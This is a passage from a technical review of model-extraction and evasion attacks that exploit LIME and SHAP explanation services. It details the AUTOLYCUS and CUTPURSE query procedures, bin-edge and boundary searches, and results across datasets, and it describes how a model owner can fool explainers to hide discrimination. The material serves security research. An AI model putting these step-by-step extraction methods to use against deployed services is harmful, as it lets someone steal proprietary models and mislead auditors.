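The attacker starts with a queue of seed inputs, n for each class. These can be real records or, if the attacker has none, invented ones. The attacker then works through the queue:

1. Send the first input to the service, which returns a class and an explanation.
2. Add the input and its class to the copy's training set. If the set already holds the maximum number of inputs for that class, drop the input and take the next one.
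3. Find the k features with the highest scores in the explanation.
4. For each of these features, make new inputs that differ from the current one in that feature alone.
5. Put the new inputs at the end of the queue, except for any that are already in the queue or the training set.

The search ends when the queue is empty or the query budget runs out. The attacker then trains a copy of the same type as the target model.

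With LIME, the new value in step 4 lies just outside the interval that the explanation gives for the feature. Oksuz and colleagues go 0.01 past the bin edge for continuous features and 1 past it for categories coded as whole numbers. With SHAP, the attacker moves the feature from its current value by a fixed distance, based on the spread of values in the attacker's own data.

The limit in step 2 keeps common classes from filling the training set, since a copy trained on very unbalanced data may never predict the rare ones. The limit can waste queries, because the attacker learns an input's class only after querying it. An optional minimum per class lets the search continue past the budget until every class has enough examples. Oksuz and colleagues advise setting this minimum close to the budget divided by the number of classes, which is about 59 for 1,000 queries and 17 classes.

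### The crop example

The crop data used by Oksuz and colleagues have seven features. In the earlier humidity example, their values are nitrogen 19, phosphorus 7, potassium 9, temperature 27.26, humidity 91.71, pH 6.97 and rainfall 101.14. The target model classifies this input as "orange". LIME ranks humidity, potassium and phosphorus highest, and its interval for humidity is above 88.50.

With k = 3, the attacker leaves the other four features alone. For humidity, they go 0.01 below the bin edge and query

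(19, 7, 9, 27.26, **88.49**, 6.97, 101.14)

The new inputs for potassium and phosphorus keep the original humidity of 91.71. An interval with two ends produces two new inputs. If temperature were in the top three and its interval ran from 25.36 to 28.41, the attacker would query one input with a temperature of 25.35 and another with 28.42.

The query with a humidity of 88.49 is useful even if the model still outputs "orange", because it gives the copy another training example. It also returns an explanation for the next bin down, which the attacker can use to lower the humidity further or change a second feature.

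New inputs join the end of the queue, so the attacker tries all the one-feature changes to the seeds before combining them. This breadth-first search prevents the descendants of one seed from using up the budget, but it also keeps the queries close to the seeds. With k = 3, each input has at most six successors, so 17 seeds, one per crop, produce up to 102 inputs in the first generation and 612 in the second. If no two inputs coincided, a budget of 1,000 queries would run out in the third generation, and no training input would differ from its seed in more than three features. Magara and colleagues criticise the attack because it may never reach regions far from every seed.

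The choice of classes may hide part of this problem. The full crop dataset has 100 records for each of 22 crops, but the experiments use only 17 crops. Oksuz and colleagues explain in an earlier version of the paper that this limits the imbalance that rare crops cause during exploration. Since no crop is rare in the data, the search presumably reached some of them too rarely.

### Agreement by number of queries

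Oksuz and colleagues tested AUTOLYCUS on six datasets and five types of target model: decision trees, random forests, logistic regression (which adds up weighted features), naive Bayes (which treats each feature as separate evidence for a class) and k-nearest neighbours (which classifies a record by the most similar training records). They set k to 3 and gave the attacker one seed per class with LIME but five with SHAP, to make up for SHAP's lack of intervals. In further runs with equal numbers of seeds, the attack did worse with SHAP than with LIME.

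Easy datasets needed few queries. On Iris, which has four measurements of flowers from three species, 10 queries brought the agreement close to 100% for most model types. Part of that agreement came from the seeds, the attacker's own data. In the earlier version of the paper, Oksuz and colleagues trained a copy of an Iris decision tree on the seeds alone, and it reached 80% agreement without any queries. Copies trained only on seeds could also be accurate on Breast Cancer, a set of tumour measurements, with five seeds per class.

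On the crop data, agreement rose more gradually because there are more classes to learn. After 1,000 queries it was close to 100% for logistic regression with LIME, and for decision trees and random forests with SHAP. On Nursery, a dataset of nursery-school applications with eight categorical features, agreement was about 91% with LIME and 81% with SHAP. On Mushroom, another categorical dataset, LIME produced near-perfect copies of the decision tree and the logistic regression, but the SHAP attack barely improved on the seeds except for logistic regression. Results on Mushroom varied widely between sets of seeds.

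The earlier version included a test on German credit applications that the later version leaves out. The target was a decision tree with 80 leaves, and after 50 queries the copy agreed with it on only 64% of test inputs. Random guessing between the two possible answers would agree on about half.

### The effect of k

A smaller k makes the search narrower and deeper, since each input has fewer successors and the search reaches later generations after fewer queries. Oksuz and colleagues varied k from 1 to 11 in LIME attacks on a logistic regression trained on Adult Income, with three seeds per class and up to 1,000 queries. Agreement never rose above 77% at k = 1 but reached 95% at k = 5 with 1,000 queries, and larger values of k added little. They conclude that the model relies on about five or six important features.

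The ceiling is low at k = 1 because LIME tends to rank the same feature first, so the attacker keeps changing that feature and hardly varies the others. The queries then provide little information about the other features' weights. Raising k solves this whether or not the ranking is accurate, because any method that changes more features produces more varied data for training the copy. The curve therefore cannot show whether LIME picked better features than random selection would have.

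### Ranked features against random ones

Magara and colleagues tested this by replacing the top k features with k random ones and leaving the rest of the attack unchanged. They used the same five model types and six datasets: crop, Adult Income, Breast Cancer, Nursery, Mushroom and Pendigits, which records handwritten digits as 16 pen coordinates. The budget was 100 queries for Breast Cancer and 1,000 for each of the others. For each of the 30 combinations of model type and dataset, they split the data in 10 different ways and retrained the target model each time.

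Ranking the features by SHAP or LIME had no reliable advantage over choosing them at random. SHAP changed agreement by −0.16 percentage points on average (95% interval −1.77 to +1.35), and LIME changed it by −0.64 points (−2.53 to +1.18).

These averages combine large gains and losses. The next table averages the published differences over the six datasets for each type of target model. Positive numbers mean the ranking helped.

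| Target model | SHAP, average | SHAP, range | LIME, average | LIME, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | −4.6 | −11.2 to +1.2 | −0.9 | −4.5 to +6.0 |
| Naive Bayes | −0.3 | −9.1 to +3.8 | −2.1 | −15.4 to +6.8 |
| k-nearest neighbours | +0.3 | −4.6 to +3.6 | +3.2 | −0.6 to +6.1 |
| Decision tree | +2.6 | −1.1 to +9.8 | −1.6 | −6.0 to +5.3 |
| Random forest | +1.3 | −1.5 to +6.9 | −1.8 | −6.9 to +7.7 |

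The largest gains from SHAP were on Mushroom, at 9.8 points for the decision tree and 6.9 for the random forest. In both cases the explainer was TreeSHAP, which computes the scores from the structure of the trees. An outsider cannot run it, so the service's ranking may have supplied information that would take many queries to get. On the same data, using Kernel SHAP's ranking against logistic regression lowered the attacker's result by 11.2 points. Magara and colleagues found no general rule for predicting which targets the ranking helps to copy.

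The losses may occur because a copy also has to learn about weak features. An evasion attacker can ignore a feature that hardly matters, but a copy of a logistic regression needs a weight for every feature. If a feature scarcely varies in the training data, the copy may give it far too large a weight. Random choice spreads the changes more evenly across features. A decision tree may ignore most features, so concentrating on a few would do less harm.

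In the same experiments, Magara and colleagues also ran the attack without bin edges, once with LIME's top features and once with random ones. On average, the ranked version was 0.6 points worse on the four datasets with continuous features but 3.8 points better on Nursery and Mushroom, which are purely categorical. For the random forest on Mushroom, it raised agreement from 66.8% to 81.5%. Magara and colleagues give no interval for this comparison, and the gain almost disappears when both versions have bin edges, but it is still a reason not to dismiss the ranking for categorical data.

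The control covers only the use of scores to choose which k features to change. An attacker could also use the size of each score to decide how far to move a feature or how many queries to use on it, but the experiments do not test either.

### What the bin edges add

To measure how much the bin edges help, Magara and colleagues gave two attackers the same LIME ranking. One queried values 1 unit outside the bin, and the other queried 1 unit above and below the current value. Using the bin edges raised agreement by 6.66 points on average, with a 95% interval from 2.70 to 11.14. The gain was statistically reliable in 12 of the 30 combinations.

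Most of this gain came from the crop data, where the edges added between 15 and 41 points, for an average of 28.3. The average over the other five datasets was only 2.3. On Pendigits, the edges added 8 to 19 points for logistic regression, naive Bayes and the decision tree, but almost nothing for the other two model types. For logistic regression on Breast Cancer, the edges lowered agreement by 10.2 points. That dataset has only 85 test records, so each disagreement counts for 1.18 points.

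The lender example shows how a bin edge can help the attacker even when it isn't one of the model's thresholds. Suppose the bin edges for debt are 8,000, 15,000 and 22,000, and the model refuses everyone who owes more than 12,000. The attacker will query an applicant with a debt just above 8,000, whom the lender approves, and one with a debt just below 15,000, whom it refuses. A decision tree trained on these answers would typically put its threshold halfway between the two debts, at 11,500. The copy then misjudges only applicants with debts between 11,500 and 12,000, even though the nearest bin edge was 3,000 away from the model's limit.

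An attacker who starts from a debt of 18,000 and moves it by 1 learns nothing from 17,999 and 18,001. Hundreds of these steps would still not show where the threshold lies between the seeds. The bin edges spread the queries over the range of values found among real applicants, with a quarter of the background records in each bin.

The edges also limit the copy's precision. Each feature has three, and the attacker queries values just below and just above each one. In the copy's training data, a continuous feature takes only these six values and the seeds' own values. If the lender's true limit were 14,500, the copy's limit would still be 11,500. Refining the estimate requires queries between the edges, which AUTOLYCUS does not send.

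This account also suggests that the test may overstate the value of the edges. If the features are in their original units, as in the crop example, a step of 1 barely changes a rainfall value of 101.14. An attacker who scaled each step to the feature's spread would cover more of its range without using any edges. Magara and colleagues did not include such an attacker in this comparison, so some of the 6.66 points may come from the size of the jump rather than its destination.

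An edge means very little when categories are coded as whole numbers. If a loan's purpose is coded as 1 for a car, 2 for furniture and 3 for education, an edge between 2 and 3 depends entirely on the order in which someone listed the purposes. LIME can treat features as categorical, but in these experiments it treated the codes in the Nursery and Mushroom datasets as continuous values.

### Where the attacker can get the edges

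Oksuz and colleagues call the bin edges "decision boundaries" but acknowledge that they may not match the target model's own boundaries. They also observe that the edges form a fixed, sorted list for each feature. The default edges are quartiles of the background data, so an attacker with similar data can estimate them without sending a query.

Magara and colleagues tested such estimates on the 12 combinations where the edges had reliably helped. They compared two versions of the attack that differed only in the source of the edges. One used edges from the target's training data, as the service would return them, and the other used edges from the attacker's own data, which came to 10% of each dataset. The version with the service's edges did 0.71 points worse on average (95% interval −1.51 to +0.01), so those edges had no advantage.

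The attacker did not need the full 10% either. The table shows gains in agreement over the attack without edges, in percentage points. For the last column, the attacker calculated the edges from only the seeds, one input per class.

| Dataset and target model | Service's edges | Edges from 10% of the data | Edges from one input per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop, logistic regression | 40.9 | 41.9 | 40.7 |
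| Crop, decision tree | 38.0 | 36.8 | 38.2 |
| Crop, naive Bayes | 24.9 | 24.1 | 23.4 |
| Crop, random forest | 22.7 | 22.4 | 20.5 |
| Crop, k-nearest neighbours | 15.2 | 17.7 | 10.9 |
| Pendigits, logistic regression | 18.6 | 20.1 | 12.9 |
| Pendigits, decision tree | 10.1 | 13.5 | 9.3 |
| Pendigits, naive Bayes | 7.9 | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| Breast Cancer, naive Bayes | 11.2 | 11.9 | 6.0 |

One input per class means 17 inputs for the crop data, 10 for Pendigits and only two for Breast Cancer. If 17 inputs were independent draws, their quartiles would typically miss the true ones by 10 to 12 percentile points. Edges this rough still produced nearly the full gain for four of the five crop models, so their exact positions matter little. Consistent with this, Oksuz and colleagues found that moderate random noise in the edges made the copies slightly better.

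The attack did worse when Magara and colleagues recalculated the edges from all the inputs queried so far instead of using the seeds. Those inputs cluster in the regions already searched, so their quartiles differ from those of ordinary records.

LIME also has an optional entropy method, which places the edges where they best separate the classes. These edges depend on labels, but Magara and colleagues calculated them without getting them from the service, using two seeds per class and the labels the target model had already returned for those seeds. In the seven combinations where entropy edges helped, using the service's edges instead of the attacker's changed the result by −2.7 to +3.7 points, with no consistent direction.

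The service's edges helped an attacker more when the attacker had never seen most of the classes. Their average advantage over the attacker's own edges was 1.18 points when the attacker had data on 11 of the 17 crops or 7 of the 10 digits, and 5.41 points with 6 crops or 4 digits. With these fewer classes, the service's edges did better in all eight combinations tested. An attacker with records of only a few crops will misjudge the usual range of humidity or rainfall, and the service's edges correct this.

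However, missing seeds lowered agreement much more than poor edges did. In the more severe case, removing the seeds for the missing classes lowered agreement by 20.2 points, while basing the edges on fewer classes lowered it by 1.3. Doing both lowered it by 26.7. Even then, the attacker's own edges raised agreement by 20.4 points compared with having none.

### An attack without explanations

These results led Magara and colleagues to design CUTPURSE, an extraction attack that never requests an explanation. Like AUTOLYCUS, it changes one feature at a time, but it chooses the features at random and uses the attacker's own bin edges. Before this search, it uses part of the budget for two other kinds of query.

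The first kind reaches parts of the input space that the seeds do not cover. The attacker creates new inputs by mixing the feature values of two existing ones or altering some values of one. They discard any that are too far from all the seeds to be realistic, then query the remaining one that differs most from the inputs they already have. If the target model's confidence is above 0.8, the attacker adds the input to the queue for the later search. This filter requires access to the model's confidence scores, which AUTOLYCUS does not need.

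The other kind looks for the boundary between two classes. The attacker takes two seeds with different labels and builds a new input from their values, moving five random features towards the second seed. The attacker sets any continuous features among the five to a bin edge, then repeatedly halves the distance between this input and the second seed, using the label of each midpoint to decide which half to keep.

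In a simplified example where only debt varies, the lender approves an application with a debt of 10,000 and refuses one with 20,000. If the true limit is 12,000, the attacker queries 15,000 (refused), 12,500 (refused), 11,250 (approved) and 11,875 (approved). Eight such queries narrow the limit to a range of about 39. This is far more precise than using bin edges alone, but it locates the boundary at only one point. CUTPURSE runs this search for up to 10 pairs of seeds.

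With a budget of 1,000 queries, these two stages use at most 95 and leave the rest for the search around the bin edges. The next table shows the percentage agreement for five versions of the attack. The first, fourth and fifth use no explanations.

| Dataset and target model | Random features, no edges | LIME ranking, no edges | AUTOLYCUS with LIME | Random features, own edges | CUTPURSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
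| Crop, logistic regression | 38.9 | 39.5 | 80.4 | 82.3 | 91.6 |
| Crop, naive Bayes | 57.5 | 56.0 | 80.9 | 72.7 | 75.4 |
| Pendigits, random forest | 47.6 | 50.5 | 51.2 | 56.7 | 73.4 |
| Adult Income, decision tree | 64.4 | 68.4 | 71.0 | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| Nursery, k-nearest neighbours | 69.0 | 80.5 | 81.5 | 76.5 | 71.0 |
| Mushroom, decision tree | 72.3 | 81.7 | 83.7 | 78.6 | 77.3 |
| Average of all 30 combinations | 68.8 | 69.6 | 76.3 | 76.8 | 80.1 |

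Replacing the whole explanation in AUTOLYCUS with random features and the attacker's own edges, taken from a few quartiles, made no clear difference overall. The two versions differ by 0.46 points on average (95% interval −1.25 to +2.19).

CUTPURSE's advantage depends on the type of data. On the four datasets with continuous features, it beat AUTOLYCUS by 6.93 points on average, and it beat the version with a LIME ranking but no bin edges by 16.29. On Nursery and Mushroom, which have categorical features, it was 2.5 points worse than AUTOLYCUS. The attack relies on bin edges, which are meaningless for categorical features, and Magara and colleagues say the attack is not intended for such data.

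Part of the 6.93 points comes from a difference in step size. CUTPURSE scales the distance past each bin edge to the feature's spread, while the version of AUTOLYCUS in this comparison always uses 1. CUTPURSE's advantage on continuous data was 5.48 points when both attacks used scaled distances and 3.96 when both used 1. It fell to 3.29 when AUTOLYCUS could use the better rule for each combination. All three differences were still statistically significant.

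The two extra stages helped with different models. In a separate experiment, the search for unfamiliar inputs added 1.8 points on average, and the search for boundaries added 1.6. Naive Bayes gained almost entirely from the search for unfamiliar inputs, which added 6.4 points, probably because naive Bayes models how the features are distributed within each class. Random forests and logistic regression gained mainly from the search for boundaries, which added 4.7 points for random forests and 2.5 for logistic regression. The experiment used the older method with a single target model per dataset, and gave the attacker LIME's explanations.

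With a small query budget, these stages can use queries that would be more useful elsewhere. At 100 queries, they take up to 55, and CUTPURSE sometimes does worse than the attacks it is meant to improve on. In the examples Magara and colleagues discuss, it overtakes those attacks by the 250-query mark. The attacks would therefore rank differently against a lender that allowed 100 applications per customer than against one that allowed 1,000.

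In the experiments, the attacker also has realistic seeds for each class and trains a copy of the same type as the target. The experiments do not cover neural networks, whose boundaries may be far more complicated to learn, or explanations based on gradients or counterfactuals.

### Reporting the best of many copies

Training a decision tree or a random forest involves random choices, so an attacker can train several different copies on the same answers. According to Magara and colleagues, the AUTOLYCUS experiments did this for each setting of the attack and reported only the copy that agreed best with the target model on the evaluation set. A real attacker could not select a copy this way without the target's answers to that set.

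Oksuz and colleagues describe their method differently. They write that they trained 50 copies with different random states, repeated each experiment 10 times for each set of seeds, and reported the average. Both accounts could be true if they selected the best of the 50 copies each time and then averaged those results. There is some support for this in their discussion of the Breast Cancer dataset, where they write that after 100 queries at least one copy is always close to perfect for every model type except decision trees. This may be hard to check in the public code, because they warn on its page that they found many bugs and runtime issues while tidying it up.

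Selecting the best copy can raise the reported figure considerably. Suppose the 50 copies agree with the target on 90% of the evaluation inputs on average, with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the results follow a normal distribution, the best copy will typically score about 94.5%. An attacker who picked a copy at random would expect 90%. The attacker could compare the copies on extra inputs labelled by the target model, but those labels would use up part of the query budget.

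Magara and colleagues instead report the average of 20 copies for decision trees and 10 for random forests. They train only one copy of each of the other three model types, where refitting on the same data should give the same model. Choosing the best copy should therefore inflate the original results mainly for trees and forests.

It cannot explain every difference between the two papers. Their results for LIME attacks on Nursery with 1,000 queries are close, at about 91% in the original and an average of 89% in the later experiments. But for logistic regression on the crop data, Oksuz and colleagues report nearly perfect agreement, while Magara and colleagues measured 80.4% with the same k, number of seeds and query budget. The choice of target may account for some of this gap. The original experiments varied the seeds but attacked a single target model per dataset and model type, while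 the later ones retrained the target on 10 splits of the data.

The often-quoted 93.7% agreement for the Adult Income decision tree comes from the original AUTOLYCUS experiments, so it may be the score of the best copy. That result used SHAP, five seeds per class and step sizes tuned for the dataset. Using LIME and one seed per class, Magara and colleagues measured 71.0% for AUTOLYCUS on a decision tree trained on their version of the same data. The set-ups differ too much to tell how much of the 93.7% was due to choosing the best copy.

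## How accurate the explanation must be for an attack to work

An attack can succeed with a poor explanation. When attackers copy a model, choosing features at random works about as well, on average, as choosing them by the explanation's ranking. How accurate the explanation must be depends on which information the attacker uses, since an explanation can rank the features correctly and still be wrong about which direction to change them or by how much.

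### What the attacker assumes

An attacker who follows an explanation assumes that a change that moves the local linear model's output will also move the target model's output. For evasion, the direction matters too. Let f be the target's score for the original class, and let g be the local linear model's prediction of that score. For an original input x and an altered input x′, the assumption is

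g(x′) < g(x) ⇒ f(x′) < f(x)

To succeed, the attacker also needs f to fall far enough to change the class.

Attacks rely on different parts of the explanation:

| What must be correct | Attack that relies on it | What the queries still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Rank | Zhu and colleagues try synonyms for the highest-ranked words first | Which synonym works |
| Sign | Amich and Eshete change binary features that support the correct class | Whether the changes are enough |
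| Sign and relative size | Quan and colleagues follow a gradient-like explanation across a whole image | How far to go |
| Where the answer changes | Garcia and colleagues draw new values from LIME's intervals | Whether the system accepts the result |

An attack that uses only the ranking of the features needs the least accuracy from the explanation. If LIME halves every coefficient, the ranking and the signs are still right, but an attacker who uses the sizes of the coefficients to calculate how far to lower a debt will lower it by twice as much as necessary.

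### Why a good fit can misplace the boundary

Local fidelity is how closely g matches f near the explained input. It can be measured by the squared error that LIME minimises, written as a weighted average:

local error = Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ π(z)

In the earlier example with four loan applications, the local error is about 0.0006, so the two models typically differ by its square root, 0.024. That is small for probabilities between 0.20 and 0.80, but it may still be too large to find the lender's limit. Suppose LIME fitted its line to the debt itself instead of to bins. If the refusal probability changes by 0.01 for every 1,000 of debt, an error of 0.024 shifts the predicted limit by 2,400. If it changes by 0.10, the shift is only 240. The same fit is therefore least useful where the target's output changes slowly.

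A low average error can also hide a local model's failure on the inputs that the attacker wants. If the lender approves only 1% of the altered copies by weight, a local model that predicts refusal for all of them has an error of 0.01, even though it misses every successful application. Only an exact decision rule guarantees where a boundary lies.

### Two features that cancel out

A linear model adds up the effects of separate features, so it fails if the effect of one feature depends on another. The simplest case is "exclusive or", where the answer is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds.

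Suppose a lender refuses anyone whose country of residence differs from the country of their bank account, and only France and Germany are possible. An applicant lives in France and has a German account. She can get approval by changing either country, but changing both creates a new mismatch. If both countries are equally common in LIME's altered copies, the four combinations have these weights:

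| Residence | Account | Approval | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | Germany | 0 | 1 |
| Germany | Germany | 1 | q |
| France | France | 1 | q |
| Germany | France | 0 | q² |

Here q = exp(−1 / 2ν²), and ν is the kernel width. Keeping her original residence lowers approval by 1 if the account is unchanged and raises it by 1 if the account has changed. The coefficient is the weighted average of the two effects:

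(−1 + q) / (1 + q) = −(1 − q) / (1 + q)

The account gets the same coefficient. With equal weights, q is 1 and both coefficients are zero, although changing either field would reverse the decision. As the kernel narrows, q approaches zero and both coefficients approach −1, which correctly tells the attacker to change one of the fields. The table shows the effect of the width on the coefficients and on the local model's predictions of approval:

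| Kernel width | Each coefficient | Prediction, one field changed (truth: 1) | Prediction, both changed (truth: 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very wide | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.06 (default for two features) | −0.22 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | −0.76 | 0.79 | 1.55 |
| 0.3 | −0.99 | 0.99 | 1.98 |

With a narrow kernel, the local model is accurate when one field changes but much less accurate when two do. An attacker who changes both fields because each has a coefficient of −0.99 will be refused again.

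The sign of a coefficient can also be wrong. Suppose the two features are continuous, and leaving the original bin has the same effect as changing the country. Three of the four bins LIME samples from are outside the original one, so the other feature has usually changed as well. Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for LIME's coefficients then gives (3q − 1) / (3q + 1), which is +0.32 at the default width. The attacker would conclude that both features already help the applicant and should stay as they are.

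SHAP also gives both countries a score of zero if its reference input has both changed. Testing one field at a time works better here, finding both solutions in three queries, including one on the original input. But in the earlier film-review example, deleting one word at a time missed both words that LIME's random masks found. Neither method is reliably better, because the result depends on how the features interact.

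### When LIME recovers the gradient

LIME works best on linear models. *Explaining the Explainer*, an earlier paper by Garreau and von Luxburg, proves that LIME's coefficients for a linear model are proportional to the gradient, given enough altered copies of the input. The proof assumes normally distributed data, no penalty on the coefficients, and weights that depend on each copy's actual distance from the input instead of on the number of changed bins.

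The constant of proportionality differs between features, however. Their example is a model with ten features that uses only two of them:

f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂

LIME correctly gives the other eight features coefficients of about zero. It also gets the signs of x₁ and x₂ right, but their coefficients are 11.4 and −4.1 even though their slopes are the same size. If the slope for x₂ were doubled to −20, its coefficient would be −8.2, and LIME would wrongly rank it below x₁. Garreau and von Luxburg advise readers not to take the size of the coefficients too seriously.

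The bins cause the discrepancy. For a linear model, each coefficient equals the feature's slope times the difference between the feature's weighted average value inside the original bin and its weighted average value outside. If the two averages are equal, the coefficient is zero and LIME misses the feature. In the example above, this happens to x₂ when the kernel width is 0.53 instead of 1, while x₁'s coefficient stays nonzero.

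The same can happen with LIME's default weights. Suppose the refusal score rises steadily with debt, and the average debts in the four bins are 4,000, 12,000, 18,000 and 38,000. For an applicant in the third bin, the average debt inside the bin is 18,000, and the average outside it is (4,000 + 12,000 + 38,000) / 3 = 18,000. The coefficient for debt is therefore zero, however much debt affects the score. Changing the kernel width would not help, because the default weights treat all debts outside the bin alike. So LIME gives unused features a coefficient of zero, but it can also give zero to a feature the model uses.

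LIME does not bin features for text and images, and the theory is more favourable there. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) shows that for a linear text classifier, LIME's coefficient for a word is about 1.36 times the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's TF-IDF value. TF-IDF is higher for words that are frequent in the text but rare elsewhere. Because the factor of 1.36 is the same for every word, LIME ranks words by their contributions to the score. *What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) finds that for smooth models, LIME's score for an image patch resembles the sum of Integrated Gradients over its pixels. This sum differs from the gradient at the original image because Integrated Gradients also includes gradients at points between that image and a reference image.

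Narrowing the kernel is not a practical way to make the explanation more local for tables with many features. With twenty features, an altered copy made with the default settings changes the bins of 15 on average. The chance that it changes exactly one is about 1 in 18 billion, and the closest of 5,000 copies will typically differ in seven or eight features. A narrow kernel would therefore put nearly all the weight on a few copies that are not very close. Garreau and von Luxburg acknowledge that their guarantee is hard to use for kernel widths below 1 with more than about ten features. The AUTOLYCUS attack of Oksuz and colleagues changes one feature at a time, so it relies on LIME to predict the effect of a kind of change that almost never appears among LIME's altered copies.

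### Random samples and rival methods

Random variation in the altered copies can also change the ranking, especially if the attacker uses fewer of them to save queries. Suppose two fields have true coefficients of 0.10 and 0.05, and the attacker sees only labels, about half of which are refusals. If we ignore the weights, the attacker would rank the two fields correctly about 98% of the time with 5,000 copies and about 62% of the time with 100, compared with 50% for guessing.

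More copies reduce this noise, but explanations can also differ between nearly identical inputs. *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2021) cites a finding by Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that tiny changes to an input can drastically change its LIME or SHAP explanation. An attacker who keeps using the first ranking while altering the input may therefore be relying on an explanation that no longer applies.

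Different attribution methods often disagree about the same input. Sarpong and Commey report a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six such methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship.

*Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection* (El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues, 2026) reports even less agreement among explanations of models that look for attacks in network traffic. For one neural network, the correlation between LIME's and SHAP's rankings was −0.14. The average correlation across 66 pairs of explanations was between 0.26 and 0.31 on each of four datasets. Many of those pairs involved different models as well as different explanation methods, so the methods do not account for all of the disagreement.

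Sarpong and Commey argue that it is usually pointless to ask which of two conflicting explanations is correct, because each method defines importance differently. For an attacker, it is more practical to test whether changing the top-ranked features changes the model's answer. Two rankings can disagree and still be equally useful, since each may start with a different feature that changes the answer when altered.

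### Explanations built on unrealistic inputs

By default, LIME samples each feature of tabular data independently, so it may query a credit model about a 19-year-old with a 30-year-old bank account. The model's output affects the explanation, even though no such applicant exists.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, show how a model's owner can exploit this to hide discrimination. They combine three models. One makes the real decisions using only a sensitive feature, such as race or gender. Another uses only harmless features. The third, a random forest with 100 trees, learns to distinguish real records from altered ones and decides which of the other two answers each query:

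e(x) = f(x) if x looks real, and ψ(x) otherwise

Real applicants get answers from the discriminatory model f, while most of LIME's altered copies get answers from the harmless model ψ, so the explanation describes ψ instead of f. Slack and colleagues tested this on German credit data, crime figures for US communities, and COMPAS, which contains records on 6,172 criminal defendants. On COMPAS, the discriminatory model used only race, but LIME's top-ranked feature was always an irrelevant one that they had added.

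The explanation misleads an attacker in the same way as an auditor. In the German credit experiment, the hidden model bases its decisions on gender, while the harmless one uses the loan rate as a percentage of income. A refused applicant who trusts the explanation will change the loan rate, but she will be refused again as long as her application still looks real. The change can help her only if it makes the application look unrealistic, because the harmless model then makes the decision and might approve her.

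This problem can arise even if nobody has rigged the model. Training on real records does little to determine how a model treats impossible ones, so two models can agree on every real applicant and disagree on a 19-year-old with a 30-year-old account. El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that two models that agree on every valid input get the same explanation if the explanation method queries only valid inputs and uses the same random choices for both. If the method also queries invalid inputs, the explanations can differ.

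### Repairs to LIME's sampling

One remedy is to make the altered copies more realistic. Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020), in *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, generate them with CTGAN, a neural network that learns to imitate the records in a table. They keep the categories of the explained input fixed, and use a second network to discard copies that look artificial. The table shows how often the repaired explanation ranked the hidden sensitive feature first, in per cent:

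| Explanation | COMPAS | German credit | Communities and crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LIME | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repaired LIME | 99.9 | 60.8 | 7.0 |
| Repaired LIME, owner knows the sampler | 84.3 | 28.8 | 6.2 |

In the last row, the owner trains the detector on copies from the same CTGAN network. The repair almost completely solves the problem on COMPAS but helps much less on the other datasets. Still, on the crime data, which have 100 features, the repaired explanation puts the sensitive one in the top ten 84% of the time, compared with 9% for ordinary LIME. That would be enough for an attacker willing to try ten features. But the attacker would need real records to train the generator, or have to rely on the service to make the repair.

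El-Mahmoud and colleagues use explicit rules instead. In network traffic, for example, an average cannot exceed the corresponding maximum, and some flags can occur only with TCP. Their version of LIME draws categories from the training data, alters the continuous values, and corrects any copy that breaks a rule.

In six of 12 combinations of model and dataset, ordinary LIME chose the same top features on every run. With the repaired sampling, the average overlap between runs in those six fell to 0.575 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ordinary LIME's perfect repeatability therefore depended on its choice of altered copies and did not show that the ranking was accurate.

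It is less clear whether the repaired explanations were more accurate. In one test, El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered some features of an input and checked whether the explanation ranked them highly. The repair raised the share of altered features ranked first from 6.4% to 15.2% and improved their average rank from 73 to 41. In another test, they replaced important features with their averages and measured whether the output changed as the scores implied. For neural networks, the average correlation fell from 0.28 to −0.07 after the repair. But replacing a feature with its average can create an invalid input, so the second test shares some of ordinary LIME's weakness.

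### Simple models and neural networks

Oksuz and colleagues write that local explanations are more accurate and consistent for interpretable models, such as decision trees, than for neural networks. They give no measurement or source for this claim. If true, it would help explain why their attack works on simple models, but the theory only partly supports it.

Logistic regression fits the claim fairly well, because it adds up weighted features before converting the sum to a probability. Decision trees do not fit it, and the residence rule above is an example: it is a tree with only four leaves, yet LIME can give both of its features a coefficient of zero. Garreau and von Luxburg also find that LIME produces misleading artifacts for models that divide the input space into boxes, as trees do. A neural network, however, may be nearly linear around a particular input. LIME depends on the effects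 of the features roughly adding up near the input, and a model can be easy to read without having this property.

The extraction results of Oksuz and colleagues do not settle the question either. They attacked neural networks with one hidden layer, and some copies of the Breast Cancer network agreed with it completely after 100 queries. On Adult Income and Nursery, the LIME attack did about as well as it had on random forests. On Mushroom, extra queries barely improved the copy. They suggest that inconsistent explanations may be one reason, but also mention the complexity of the network's boundaries and the small number of queries. Their LIME attack also had trouble with a supposedly simple target, the Adult Income decision tree. Agreement is only an indirect test of an explanation's accuracy, because an attack can produce a good copy from a useless ranking.

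El-Mahmoud and colleagues' network-traffic experiments give the claim some indirect support. Repairing the sampling reversed the sign of the correlation between LIME's scores and the model's behaviour for the neural network on all four datasets, but in only one of eight cases for the tree-based models. LIME's results seemed to depend more on how it altered the inputs for the neural networks than for the tree-based models. However, the tree-based models were random forests and boosted trees, which combine many trees and are not easy to read. A direct test would have to compare the local error of LIME's explanations for single trees, logistic regressions and neural networks on the same inputs, measuring the error on altered copies that LIME had not used for the fit.

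### What an error costs the attacker

An attacker can check each guess with a query, whereas an auditor may have to rely on the explanation. Suppose one of a loan application's twenty fields can change the decision on its own, and the attacker tries five new values per field. In random order, they have to try 10.5 fields on average to find the right one, which takes about 53 queries. If an explanation ranks the right field fourth on average, they need about 20 queries. Even if it ranks the right field ninth on average, they need only 45.

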